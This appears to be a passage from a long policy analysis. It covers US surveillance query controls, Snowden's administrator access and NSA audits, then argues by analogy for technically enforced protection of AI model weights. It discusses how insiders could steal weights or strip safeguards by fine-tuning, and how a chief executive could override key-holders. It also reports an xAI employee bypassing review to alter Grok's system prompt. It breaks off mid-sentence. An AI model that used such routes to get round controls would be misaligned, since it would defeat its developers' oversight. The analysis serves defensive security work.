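Snowden had named the FBI as well as the NSA, and his description fits the FBI better. The fullest public account of the FBI's searches is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI receives only part of the data collected under Section 702, covering about 3.7 percent of the targets in 2024. But nearly every field office has people who can search that data, and between 1,500 and 2,500 of them did so in the year to April 2025.

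Software can't easily judge whether a search meets any of the written rule's three requirements. The search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, it must not pull in unnecessary material, and the person running it must have specific facts that make success reasonably likely. Until 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

From about 2016, DOJ lawyers who reviewed the FBI's searches found a growing number that broke the rule. Many agents had misunderstood it, and the software made their mistakes worse. One search system covered many databases and included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, so some agents searched intercepted messages without knowing it. Agents could also run a long list of names as a "batch job" with a single justification, so one bad decision led to thousands of improper searches.

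In 2020 and 2021, reviewers found that agents had improperly searched for members of Congress, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. After that, agents had to record a reason for each search for an American, as the NSA and CIA already did. The FBI let them pick from a menu of ready-made reasons, but the court doubted that this amounted to stating the facts. Since autumn 2021 agents have had to write the reason themselves. At first they did this after running the search but before opening the results, and some found ways to read the results without writing anything. The FBI closed this gap in September 2023 by asking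 for the reason before the search runs.

### What brought the numbers down

The published count of FBI searches for Americans has fallen sharply. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives the figure for 2025, and the inspector general's report gives the earlier ones. Each annual count covers December to November.

| Year | Searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
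|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data left out by default; lawyer's approval for large batches; reasons in the agent's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Annual training; senior approval for politically sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches; approval for all batches; one search system cut off from the data |
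| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Repair of a filter that had not recorded searches |

Probably the most important change was to the default setting in the FBI's search systems. In June and August 2021, the FBI altered these systems to leave out Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change with three months earlier that year and found a "precipitous decline" with no other apparent explanation. FBI officials told the inspector general that the old default was meant to keep agents from missing signs of an attack.

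The year 2021 is a slightly misleading baseline because a single investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the increase from 2020. The 2022 count was still 86 percent lower than the 2020 count.

The new default is still only a policy-based limit, but most of the searches it prevented were accidental. The FBI added a technically enforced limit in September 2023, when it removed the data from the system that searched many databases at once. Agents could no longer reach the data from that system, whichever options they selected.

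Approval rules probably explain much of the later fall, but nobody has measured their effect. From June 2021 an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 a batch of any size. DOJ reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches run between 2019 and 2021, and they have found two since September 2023. Searches for politicians and journalists have needed the deputy director's approval since March 2022. In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, except where lives are at risk. The FBI has so far let only lawyers give this approval.

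The software mostly does not enforce these approvals. It makes the agent enter the approver's name and the date, but the approval itself is given on a separate form. Agents ran 49 searches without the required lawyer's approval in the first year, 23 of them in the first two months, when the FBI was still adapting its software. The controls also work only if the agent marks the search as one for an American. One employee marked an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. Several officials wanted to build the approval form into the main search system, but the software is too old to allow it.

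Since 2024, the system has blocked any search whose only purpose, as stated by the agent, is to find evidence of a crime. Technical staff must run the few exceptions the law allows. The block does not stop agents who lie about their purpose.

The inspector general believes training and penalties have also helped, though again by an unknown amount. Staff who do not complete a course each year lose access. Since June 2023, careless searches can lead to suspension. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under the new procedures, found negligence in six and referred one employee for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. Some officials worry that the pressure has gone too far. They told the inspector general that colleagues talked about "FISA jail" and that agents might be avoiding searches they ought to run.

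A change in how the government counts searches explains some of the confusion about these figures, but not the fall. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the government first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. It then stopped counting repeated searches for the same person, which lowered the totals to the 2,964,643 and 119,383 in the table. Searches fell by more than 90 percent under either method, but comparing an old figure with a new one is misleading.

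### The inspector general's findings and the critics' doubts

In the year after the 2024 law, DOJ lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches (including repeats) that the FBI had marked as being for Americans and found that 127, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the basic three-part test: 37 because the agent misspelled the search term, 13 because the agent made the search broader than the approved version, and 18 because there were not enough facts to justify the search. In 2021, 9.4 percent of the searches that DOJ reviewed failed the test.

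The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be doing widespread improper searches, but it would not call the problem solved after a single year. The office did not judge any searches itself. It relied on DOJ lawyers, who have no direct access to the FBI's systems and work from logs the FBI sends them. If the FBI's software does not record a search, the lawyers are unlikely to find it.

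An FBI feature called the participants filter let an agent reading a foreign target's messages choose someone from a list of the target's contacts and see only that person's messages. This was in effect a search for the person, who might well be an American, but the system did not log it as a search or require a reason or approval. DOJ lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024. The FBI switched it off in early 2025 and later brought back a version that records each use.

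Just Security argues that the real totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown, which seems right. The fact sheet's 98.9 percent compliance rate has the same weakness, because it covers only searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans. DOJ responds that the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search, so most uses of it would probably have passed the basic test if the earlier search did. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without records.

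Agents clicking on a filter by hand are unlikely to account for hundreds of thousands of missing searches, so the long fall since 2021 is probably real. The small recent figures are much less reliable. The rise from 5,518 to 7,413 could reflect more searching or just better records.

Critics also argue that, however few searches the FBI runs, the Fourth Amendment requires a judge to approve a search for an American's messages in advance, and that review by the FBI's own lawyers and auditors is no substitute. The government used to reply that warrants for so many searches would overwhelm the courts. That reply is weaker if there are now only a few thousand searches a year. In 2024 a warrant requirement fell one vote short of passing in the House of Representatives.

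### Section 702 after the lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). In *backdoor searches*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Cushing blame President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he could not pass.

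The collection continued because the surveillance court approves it for a year at a time, and the law allows it until the current approval runs out. The court gave its latest approval in March 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so American companies still have to hand over data. The FBI's search rules are part of the same yearly package, so they presumably also remain in force.

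In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that leading Democrats Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. As of early December Congress had not done so, and members were still arguing about whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill and whether to require warrants.

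They are doing so without a public version of the court's latest findings. According to *Senators* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting, the court objected in its March ruling to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records, but it approved another year of surveillance. If these filters are different from the one the FBI repaired in 2025, Just Security was right to worry that other systems might contain similar tools.

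The government must declassify and publish important FISA court rulings, and the 180-day deadline for one of them passed on 13 September. Baratta (2026) reported the delay that month in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has sued to obtain the ruling.

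### Was Snowden right about the searches?

Snowden was mostly right on his main point. In 2013, the FBI's systems would run almost any search of Section 702 data by an authorised agent, and to a large extent they still do. NSA employees had been able to use the agency's systems to search for former girlfriends. The Emphatic Access Restriction was an exception that Snowden did not mention, but it protected only one database of phone records, and he was talking about "raw SIGINT databases" in general.

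He was less accurate about audits, which he called "easily fooled by fake justifications". They were weak in places, and one NSA database had none for almost three years, but an audit caught the 2005 search within days, and DOJ's reviews exposed most of the FBI's violations. Audits did badly when auditors didn't know that a database or filter existed, which is a different problem from being fooled.

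Snowden's claim that the rules "can change at any time" is truer of some rules than others. In 2021, DOJ's leaders could order a new default at the FBI within months, and they could have reversed it just as quickly. Congress wrote the default into law in 2024, which made it much harder to reverse. A court set the suspicion standard for phone records, and the NSA had no power to change it, though the agency misread it for years.

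US surveillance policy has tightened several times, contrary to Edward Snowden's claim in June 2013 that policy "only loosens." The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already tightened the NSA's access to phone records in 2009, although its order was still secret when he made the claim. Congress ended the bulk collection of those records in 2015. The NSA later stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, as Masnick and Cushing note. The FBI's rules have become stricter almost every year since 2018.

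Some limits have also loosened. In 2006 and 2007 the court widened the set of terrorist groups whose numbers the NSA could search for. After the 2024 law, the FBI stopped requiring agents to get a lawyer's approval to search for people with academic ties. The FBI's internal audit office lost its separate status in 2025, and DOJ's legal duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by April 2026.

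Snowden was partly right about where the pressure for tighter limits comes from. Nearly all of the tightening followed intervention by the court, DOJ or Congress, usually after years of violations. The FBI began requiring approval for large batches on its own initiative, but only after its record had become an embarrassment. In an organisation without a court or legislature overseeing it, the rules might well change in the direction he described.

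## Administrators who can bypass the limits

The Emphatic Access Restriction blocked analysts' unapproved searches. Administrators can often open or copy a file without running a search, so a control that only checks queries does not stop them.

Snowden was an administrator for most of the time he was copying documents. On 18 June 2013, Keith Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had that level of access to parts of the NSA's networks. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors.

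### What Snowden could reach and copy

The most detailed official account is a 2016 report by the House Intelligence Committee, which is openly hostile to Snowden. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Barton Gellman, who had broken the PRISM story with Snowden's help, called the report's summary "aggressively dishonest" in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Much of the explanation of how Snowden took the files is still secret, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) noted.

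The basic facts are fairly well established, because officials admitted them early even though they embarrassed the NSA. Snowden worked at NSA Hawaii from spring 2012, and part of his job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers. One official told NPR (2013) that people had seen him moving documents, "but it was his job". Alexander said no red flags went up, according to Rappler.

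Snowden's methods did not require advanced computer skills, according to the committee's report. He used download tools that the NSA made available to administrators, and he used his privileges to search colleagues' network drives. A fellow administrator once noticed how full Snowden's drive was and asked what he was doing. Snowden said he was downloading software patches. Such downloads were a normal part of his work, so automatic checks on network traffic also missed the copying.

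Snowden had permission to move files around the NSA's network, but policy prohibited him from taking them out of it. The agency's systems could alert security staff when someone tried to remove data, but some workstations had a gap that the agency apparently did not know about, and no alarm went off when he took the files.

Other parts of the story are disputed:

- **Passwords.** The committee says Snowden misled several colleagues into giving him their login details, and that one of them later lost his security clearance and resigned. Snowden said in 2014 that he had never stolen passwords or tricked his co-workers.
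- **The number of files.** The committee and the Pentagon's inspector general both say he took about 1.5 million documents. In December 2013 VOA carried a Reuters report that gave 1.7 million, but this was the number he was believed to have "accessed", which is not the same as copied. Nobody outside the government can check either figure.
- **The starting date.** Snowden has said that his breaking point was misleading testimony to Congress by the Director of National Intelligence in March 2013. The committee dates his first mass downloads to July 2012, eight months earlier. This matters for judging his motives, but the security failure is the same either way.

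### What the NSA announced

On 18 June 2013 Alexander said the NSA was considering employing fewer administrators and pairing up staff before they opened classified documents, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013). Within a week he went further and said the agency was putting in place a "two-man rule", a form of dual authorisation.

According to a news report quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the rule was in force by July. Administrators could now open or move key information only with a colleague present, and entering a server room took two people. Alexander added that some 15,000 sites had to be fixed. But according to Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair*, he was still only considering two-person authentication for moving documents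 when he spoke at a security conference that month.

In August he announced that the NSA was cutting its administrators by about 90 percent and automating much of their work, as The Fiscal Times reported. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that this was possible, because computer systems need trusted people to run them and an agency of that size needs thousands. In September the NSA's chief technologist told NPR that staff could now use removable media, such as thumb drives, only in areas under two-person control.

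In December Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's response to the leaks, told Reuters that there were 41 technical measures, including tagging data to track it and two-person control of every place where someone could access it.

Ledgett also explained why an earlier measure had failed. After the WikiLeaks disclosures, President Obama had ordered agencies to install software that detects insider threats. The NSA was ahead of other agencies in installing it, but had not finished when Snowden was copying files, which Ledgett called "a really opportune time" for Snowden.

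The government had announced a safeguard, but the NSA had installed it on only some of its machines. A limit that covers 95 percent of the machines may stop 95 percent of accidents, but it is much less effective against a deliberate thief, who can look for a machine in the other 5 percent. Administrators are the people most likely to know where those machines are.

### What the 2016 audit found

Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden used. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until The New York Times sued for a copy (Kahn, 2017).

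By then the NSA's list had settled at 40 measures, and the agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors picked seven they considered especially important for controlling insiders and visited four sites. They found that two of the seven worked, two worked in part and three did not.

| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | The NSA sorted administrators into tiers with different levels of access |
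| Count of administrators | Effective | The NSA identified them and removed privileges from users who did not need them |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Server racks or other sensitive equipment stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | The extra check did not apply to all high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | The monitoring did not cover everyone with privileged access |
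| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose steadily after a recount |
| Fewer people allowed to transfer data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose for a year after a recount |

The last two measures failed partly because the NSA did not know how many people had each kind of access to begin with. Its figure for privileged users came from a spreadsheet it no longer had. It took privileges away from some users, made them apply again, and treated the new total as a reduction. The list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials compared the number of new applications with an earlier estimate they admitted they could not support, and declared the measure complete.

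The public version of the audit leaves out the numbers, so readers can't tell exactly how close the NSA came to Alexander's 90 percent, but the steady rise in privileged users suggests it was not very close.

The NSA told the Department of Defense Inspector General that its progress was "a good news story" and that it had hurried because the danger was urgent. The auditors accepted that the agency had rushed, but found that it had reported measures as complete when they were only partly done. In some cases, officials declared a measure finished before writing the internal report on it. The audit provides little evidence about the other 33 measures, since the auditors chose the seven they examined for their risk and not at random. It is still strong evidence against accepting an organisation's own list of completed safeguards without checking it.

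### The 2017 audit and the Teixeira leak

Most of the findings in a second audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), are censored, but its recommendations are clearer. The auditors told the NSA to identify every device on its networks, count and locate its isolated networks, and find the desktop computers on which nobody was monitoring users.

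The NSA accepted the criticism and acknowledged its "inability to fully implement our plans". One cause was that, until August 2016, its chief information officer set policy for all the agency's computers but directly managed only some of them. The NSA had not fully mapped some of its systems and so could not protect them, as had happened with the phone records in 2009.

The NSA said it aimed to ensure that no administrator could act unobserved or cover their tracks, and it expected to finish the work by mid-2018. Even if it succeeded, monitoring administrators would not have stopped them from copying files.

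In 2023 it emerged that Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had shared classified documents online. He pleaded guilty the following year. His job gave him access to the Pentagon's top-secret intelligence network, one of the two networks from which Snowden had taken files a decade earlier.

The Air Force's inspector general found that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but "do not require access to intelligence content", according to Defense One (2023). Encryption can often let administrators maintain a system without reading its contents, as long as they do not hold the key. In Teixeira's unit, however, many people treated access to the network as permission to read what was on it, and ignored the rule that they needed a valid reason.

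Supervision also failed. Several officials knew about Teixeira's suspicious behaviour and intentionally did not take the action required of them, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). The inspector general counted this failure to act among the main causes of the leak, according to Benjamin's *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (2023). The case is not evidence about the NSA's controls, because Teixeira worked for a different organisation. But it does suggest that the government had not applied the main lesson of the Snowden leak everywhere it was needed. That lesson was to separate running a system from reading its contents.

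### Limits that also stop whistleblowers

Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) objected to the two-man rule almost as soon as Alexander mentioned it. It argued that the public had just learned about surveillance on a scale few people had suspected, and the agency responded by making it harder for the next person to reveal it.

The objection is serious because software cannot detect why somebody is copying a file. A whistleblower usually needs documents, since an agency can easily deny an unsupported story about a secret programme. If the NSA's controls had worked perfectly in 2012, Americans might not have learned in 2013 that the government was collecting their phone records in bulk, and Congress might not have ended the practice two years later.

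Some limits hinder whistleblowers more than others. According to the committee, most of Snowden's files had nothing to do with privacy, and by August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than one in a thousand of them. A limit on bulk copying would have stopped most of what he did while still allowing a whistleblower to take the ten documents needed to prove their case, though it would also allow a spy to take the ten most valuable ones. Strict dual authorisation would hinder whistleblowers much more, because they would have to persuade a colleague to join them before copying anything.

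### Can official channels replace leaks?

The usual answer is to give insiders a protected way to report wrongdoing. An inspector general or a congressional committee has the clearance to examine secret documents where they are stored. The whistleblower then only has to say where to look, and the agency can keep strict limits on copying.

The House Intelligence Committee argues that Snowden could have taken his concerns to Congress. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff and contractors do so, and the committee says it routinely receives such complaints. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with any official. He asked an NSA lawyer only whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. Ledgett also said that Snowden had not used the channels available to him. Snowden says he told more than ten officials about his concerns. The lack of any record weakens his claim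 but does not disprove it, because the committee's staff did not speak to his colleagues directly.

Snowden also says he would have faced retaliation. The committee replies that laws and regulations protected him, but the details in its own report suggest that this protection was limited. The 1998 law does not explicitly forbid reprisals. A Defense Department regulation did, but a separate law protecting contractors mainly covered complaints about contracts, which were not his concern.

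An official channel might not have helped even if whistleblowers had been perfectly protected, because their complaints would have gone to people who may already have approved the programme. The surveillance court had authorised the bulk collection of phone records, and the intelligence committees had been overseeing the NSA all along. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that those committees did not "accurately comprehend or effectively represent" the range of public concern about surveillance, and argued that the later efforts at reform would have been unnecessary if they had.

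Official channels are much better suited to complaints that somebody is breaking the rules than to complaints about the rules themselves. An employee who saw a colleague listening to a girlfriend's calls could have reported it to the inspector general with a good chance of success, and without copying anything. Snowden's main complaint was that the rules allowed too much and that the public did not know what they were. An inspector general can't change a statute or publish a secret court order, so a protected channel for such complaints would have to reach someone who had not approved the programme and who had the power to make it public.

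## The argument from the NSA to AI companies, premise by premise

The NSA's experience is a reason to worry about AI companies only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At the NSA, rules forbade actions that the agency's systems would still carry out.
2. Limits of this kind fail when people make mistakes, or give way when the people in charge want something else.
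3. AI companies protect their model weights and training data with limits of the same kind.
4. The harm when such a limit fails at an AI company is at least as serious.

Therefore, model weights and training data need technically enforced limits.

This is an argument by analogy, which starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such arguments usually make their conclusions more or less probable but do not prove them.

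The NSA's record matters mainly for the second premise, because it shows what happened to written rules over many years in an organisation with lawyers, auditors and trained staff. A difference between the NSA and an AI company therefore weakens the argument if it makes rules less likely to fail at the company, or makes a failure there less harmful.

### How well the NSA's record supports the argument

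The first premise is not trivial for analysts, because software can stop an analyst who has no control over it. It would be true but trivial if policy were all that ever restricts anyone, as Kevin Drum complained in Mother Jones. A better objection is that the NSA did block some searches by technical means from February 2009. But it built that block because the written rule had failed, which if anything supports the argument.

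Drum also wrote that Snowden had presented no evidence of the NSA abusing its legal powers, and that people who disliked spying on foreigners really disagreed with US policy. That was a fair reading in June 2013. Records the government later released showed thousands of violations, mostly due to confusion.

These records are good evidence that rules fail through error, but weaker evidence of what happens when leaders want something the rules don't allow. The clearest example of that came earlier, when President Bush authorised the NSA, from October 2001, to collect some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the surveillance statute appeared to require. The National Research Council treated such misuse of an agency's capabilities as a separate threat from lone insiders and outside hackers.

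The best objection to the second premise is that the FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply after 2021, even though the software did not strictly enforce most of the new rules. Meanwhile, some of the NSA's technical limits failed. Someone could reasonably conclude that the agencies needed better rules more than better software.

However, the FBI improved only after years of outside pressure, and it had room to learn from its mistakes because most improper searches did limited damage. Its new rules also worked mainly on careless agents. A better default setting will not stop somebody who has decided to steal a file. The evidence therefore best supports a narrower version of the second premise, that rules can reduce mistakes under continued outside pressure but do little against a determined insider.

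### One search and one copy

An improper search usually exposes one person or a few, so even if a small share of searches are improper, most people's messages stay unread. With model weights, one successful copy exposes the whole model, so the chance that *anyone* succeeds matters much more than the average employee's honesty.

The risk of theft rises with the number of people who have access. As an invented example, suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, that they act independently, and that nothing else stops them. If 1,000 people have access, the chance of at least one theft within five years is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39 percent. With 50 people who are just as honest, it is about 2.5 percent.

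Looking data up is different from copying it, and both happened at the NSA. Snowden's copying is a closer precedent for the theft of model weights than the searches he described, because one insider took a huge number of files and the agency could not get them back. The improper searches are a closer precedent for misuse of an AI company's stored user conversations, which an employee could look through one account at a time.

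The argument therefore works better as two arguments, one about copying weights and one about reading people's data. The remaining differences between the NSA and AI companies affect each argument differently.

### Who needs the raw weights

An intelligence analyst has to read messages, so no guard can prevent all misuse of them. AI researchers, by contrast, need the model's answers or measurements of what happens inside it, but they rarely need their own copy of the weights. In principle, a guard could let them do their work and still block every attempt to copy the weights.

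*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, builds on this idea. It would keep the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated network that runs only code that has passed tests and carries an approved digital signature. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside the enclave, and experiments that the AI models design and run would take place outside it.

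Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that so many teams help to gather the data for a large model and train it that a lot of staff can end up able to reach the weights. As an initial defence, it proposes giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. So "few people need raw weights" is a claim about how a company could organise its work, and may not be true of any particular company.

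Blocking copies also fails to prevent other kinds of misuse. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Forethought, a research organisation, points out that technical staff often fine-tune models, or train them further for some purpose. An insider could use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards without stealing the weights.

The contrast with readable data is clearest for a company's knowledge of how to train models. RAND, a policy research institute, notes that a company can keep weights on secured servers, but that such knowledge is also in documents, code and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole many documents about the company's AI technology to benefit China. The case shows that insiders at AI companies sometimes steal, although what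 the engineer took was closer to the NSA's documents than to model weights.

### Whose interests the limit protects

The best reason to expect AI companies to do better than the NSA did is probably that a company that guards its weights is protecting its own investment. The NSA's search rules protected people outside the agency, so obeying them did little for the NSA's own work and could mean missing a lead. A company also answers to owners who can replace its managers, customers who can leave and regulators who can penalise it, whereas the NSA works in secret and only a few overseers can see what it does.

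But the company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Gekker and colleagues argue that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while benefits such as national security are spread across society, so companies will invest too little. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclosed that the firm could profit from their recommendations. The reasoning is standard economics, though, and its validity doesn't depend on their interests.

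Customers and owners also provide weak oversight, because they usually cannot see how well a company protects its weights. A customer will notice if a chatbot is slow, but not if 500 employees could copy the model.

The NSA operated in secret but was still bound by law, and a court took away its power to decide which phone numbers it searched. An AI company sets the limits on its own staff and can change them, unless the law requires otherwise.

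The company's self-interest is a much weaker protection for users' conversations, because the data is useful to the company and the rule restricting its use protects the users. The NSA was in the same position with its databases.

### When the agency is the party to keep out

The NSA already had the data, and the difficulty was restraining its staff. An AI company may want to keep out, among others, a foreign intelligence service or the company's own government, and these are quite different problems.

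The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes a foreign operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A written rule does not restrain people who never agreed to follow it. The case for technical limits is therefore strong here even without the NSA analogy, except where the foreign service recruits an employee.

The company's own government may not need to break in. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The directive restricted access to the models and did not demand the weights,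 but it shows that a government can get what it wants by giving orders to the people who control the safeguards.

Government agencies can also help AI companies protect their models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned AI companies that six Chinese firms were extracting capabilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Gekker and colleagues want government agencies to test AI companies' defences, because agencies have attack methods and intelligence that private testers lack. This is sensible, but an agency that tests a company's defences also learns where they are weak, a problem the NSA never had with its own databases.

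### Whether the harm is as serious

RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that stolen weights would give an attacker the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Improper surveillance searches, by contrast, have happened many thousands of times, so the fourth premise compares a well-documented harm with one that is mostly a forecast.

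The lack of confirmed thefts is only slightly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try not to leave evidence and a company might not announce a theft it discovered. More importantly, waiting for a confirmed theft before acting is a bad policy when the loss is permanent. The harm from a theft also depends on the model. Stealing an old, weak model may cost the company money but poses little danger to the public.

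Another objection is that a rival can copy much of what a model does without touching the weights. In distillation, the rival collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. This was the method in the September warning, and it makes securing the weights less useful. Still, distillation produces an imitation, while a thief with the weights has the model itself, possibly a version the company decided not to release. The company can also look for suspicious accounts and close them to limit distillation.

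The claim "at least as serious" is stronger than necessary. Reading a stranger's private messages and running a stolen model are hard to rank because the harms are so different. It would suffice to show that a theft could be harmful enough to justify the measures needed to prevent it.

Technical enforcement may be a heavy burden. Under the draft standard, each weight enclave would have to fit inside a single facility, with strict limits on how fast data could leave, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The National Research Council declined to say whether agencies should adopt stronger automatic controls, because the answer depended on the controls' cost and value. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that rules alone are inadequate. They do not establish how much technical enforcement a company should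 use, which should be different for a frontier model and a minor one.

### A model whose weights are published

If a company posts its model's weights on the internet for anyone to download, a technical limit on copying them would be pointless. The company may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but this limit is purely policy-based, because the model will run on the user's machine whether or not the user obeys the licence.

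The argument's conclusion is therefore false for published weights and needs the qualification "if the company means to keep them secret". Publication can't be undone, so the company has good reason to require more than one person's approval before the upload starts.

Some control may remain after a model is openly released. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, cites a letter arguing that most people will use the largest open models through cloud companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit usage. The developer of Kimi K3, one such model, recommends running it on 64 or more specialised AI chips. These controls bind customers who cannot afford the hardware, but not a government or a large company. The same paper advises organisations that rely on open models to keep their own copies in case they lose access to the source. A later ban on distribution would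 likewise do little to stop anyone who already has the files.

Stealing a secret model adds little danger to the public if an equally capable one is free to download. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models are more capable on average. It also says that stolen weights are likely to pose risks similar to those of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. A company can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if the results are alarming, whereas a thief may take a model that is untested or was held back. Theft can also give a powerful model to one government or gang in secret, while publication gives it to everyone, including people working on defences.

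A company that publishes its weights still has to protect its users' conversations and any private material in its training data.

### A chief executive who can command every key holder

Suppose a company encrypts its model weights and divides the key among five employees, so that any three of them can unlock the files together. One or two employees cannot steal the model, but the chief executive could still order all five to unlock it.

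The encryption works perfectly, but whether the files stay locked depends on the employees. At least three would have to refuse the chief executive's order, and the chief executive can fire them. The limit is therefore technically enforced against a lone insider but close to policy-based against the chief executive. Requiring all five parts of the key would let a single employee block the order, but then one lost part or one resentful employee could lock the company out of its own model.

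*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, suggests borrowing from the dual controls on nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful partly because those controls also leave the person at the top unchecked. The two officers in an American missile crew check each other, but both are supposed to carry out the president's launch order.

The chief executive may also not be breaking any rule, because running the company includes deciding where its models go. A limit exists only if someone with authority over the chief executive, such as the board or a legislature, has set one. To enforce that limit technically, the company would have to give an essential part of the key to somebody the chief executive cannot fire.

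This case matters because Forethought considers senior executives the most significant insider threat to AI projects. In its report, Forethought concedes that a leader who wants power could remove technical protections, but argues that removal gets harder as a company installs more of them, and that many people would abuse their position only if an easy opportunity came up. This seems right about opportunists, but the protections mainly delay a determined leader and let more people know what is happening, which helps only if one of them objects.

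### A block that one engineer can delete

Suppose the company's software blocks every attempt to download the weights, but one engineer can remove the block without anyone's approval. For that engineer, the block is close to a written rule, as a search filter is for an administrator who can edit it. The company could still truthfully tell the public that its systems block downloads of the weights.

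Something like this has happened to a less important control, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the AI company xAI gives its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, adding an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to a co-founder's public statement reported by Fortune (2025). That May, after another unauthorised change, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes, according to VentureBeat.

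These incidents involved instructions, not weights, which a company would presumably guard more carefully. But they show that people can get around a review process. They also came to light because users could see the results, as in February, when users read the new instruction themselves. If an engineer quietly removed a block on copying weights, users would not notice, because the chatbot would behave exactly as before.

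### What would settle the third premise

The premise that AI companies rely on limits like the NSA's is a factual claim about people who already have access and administrators who can change who has it. AI companies use passwords, encryption and access lists, and most of their employees cannot open the weights at all. The NSA had such controls too, so their presence at AI companies does not refute the premise.

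*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes evidence that companies should report about insiders, and much of it would help to answer the question. The most useful facts would be these:

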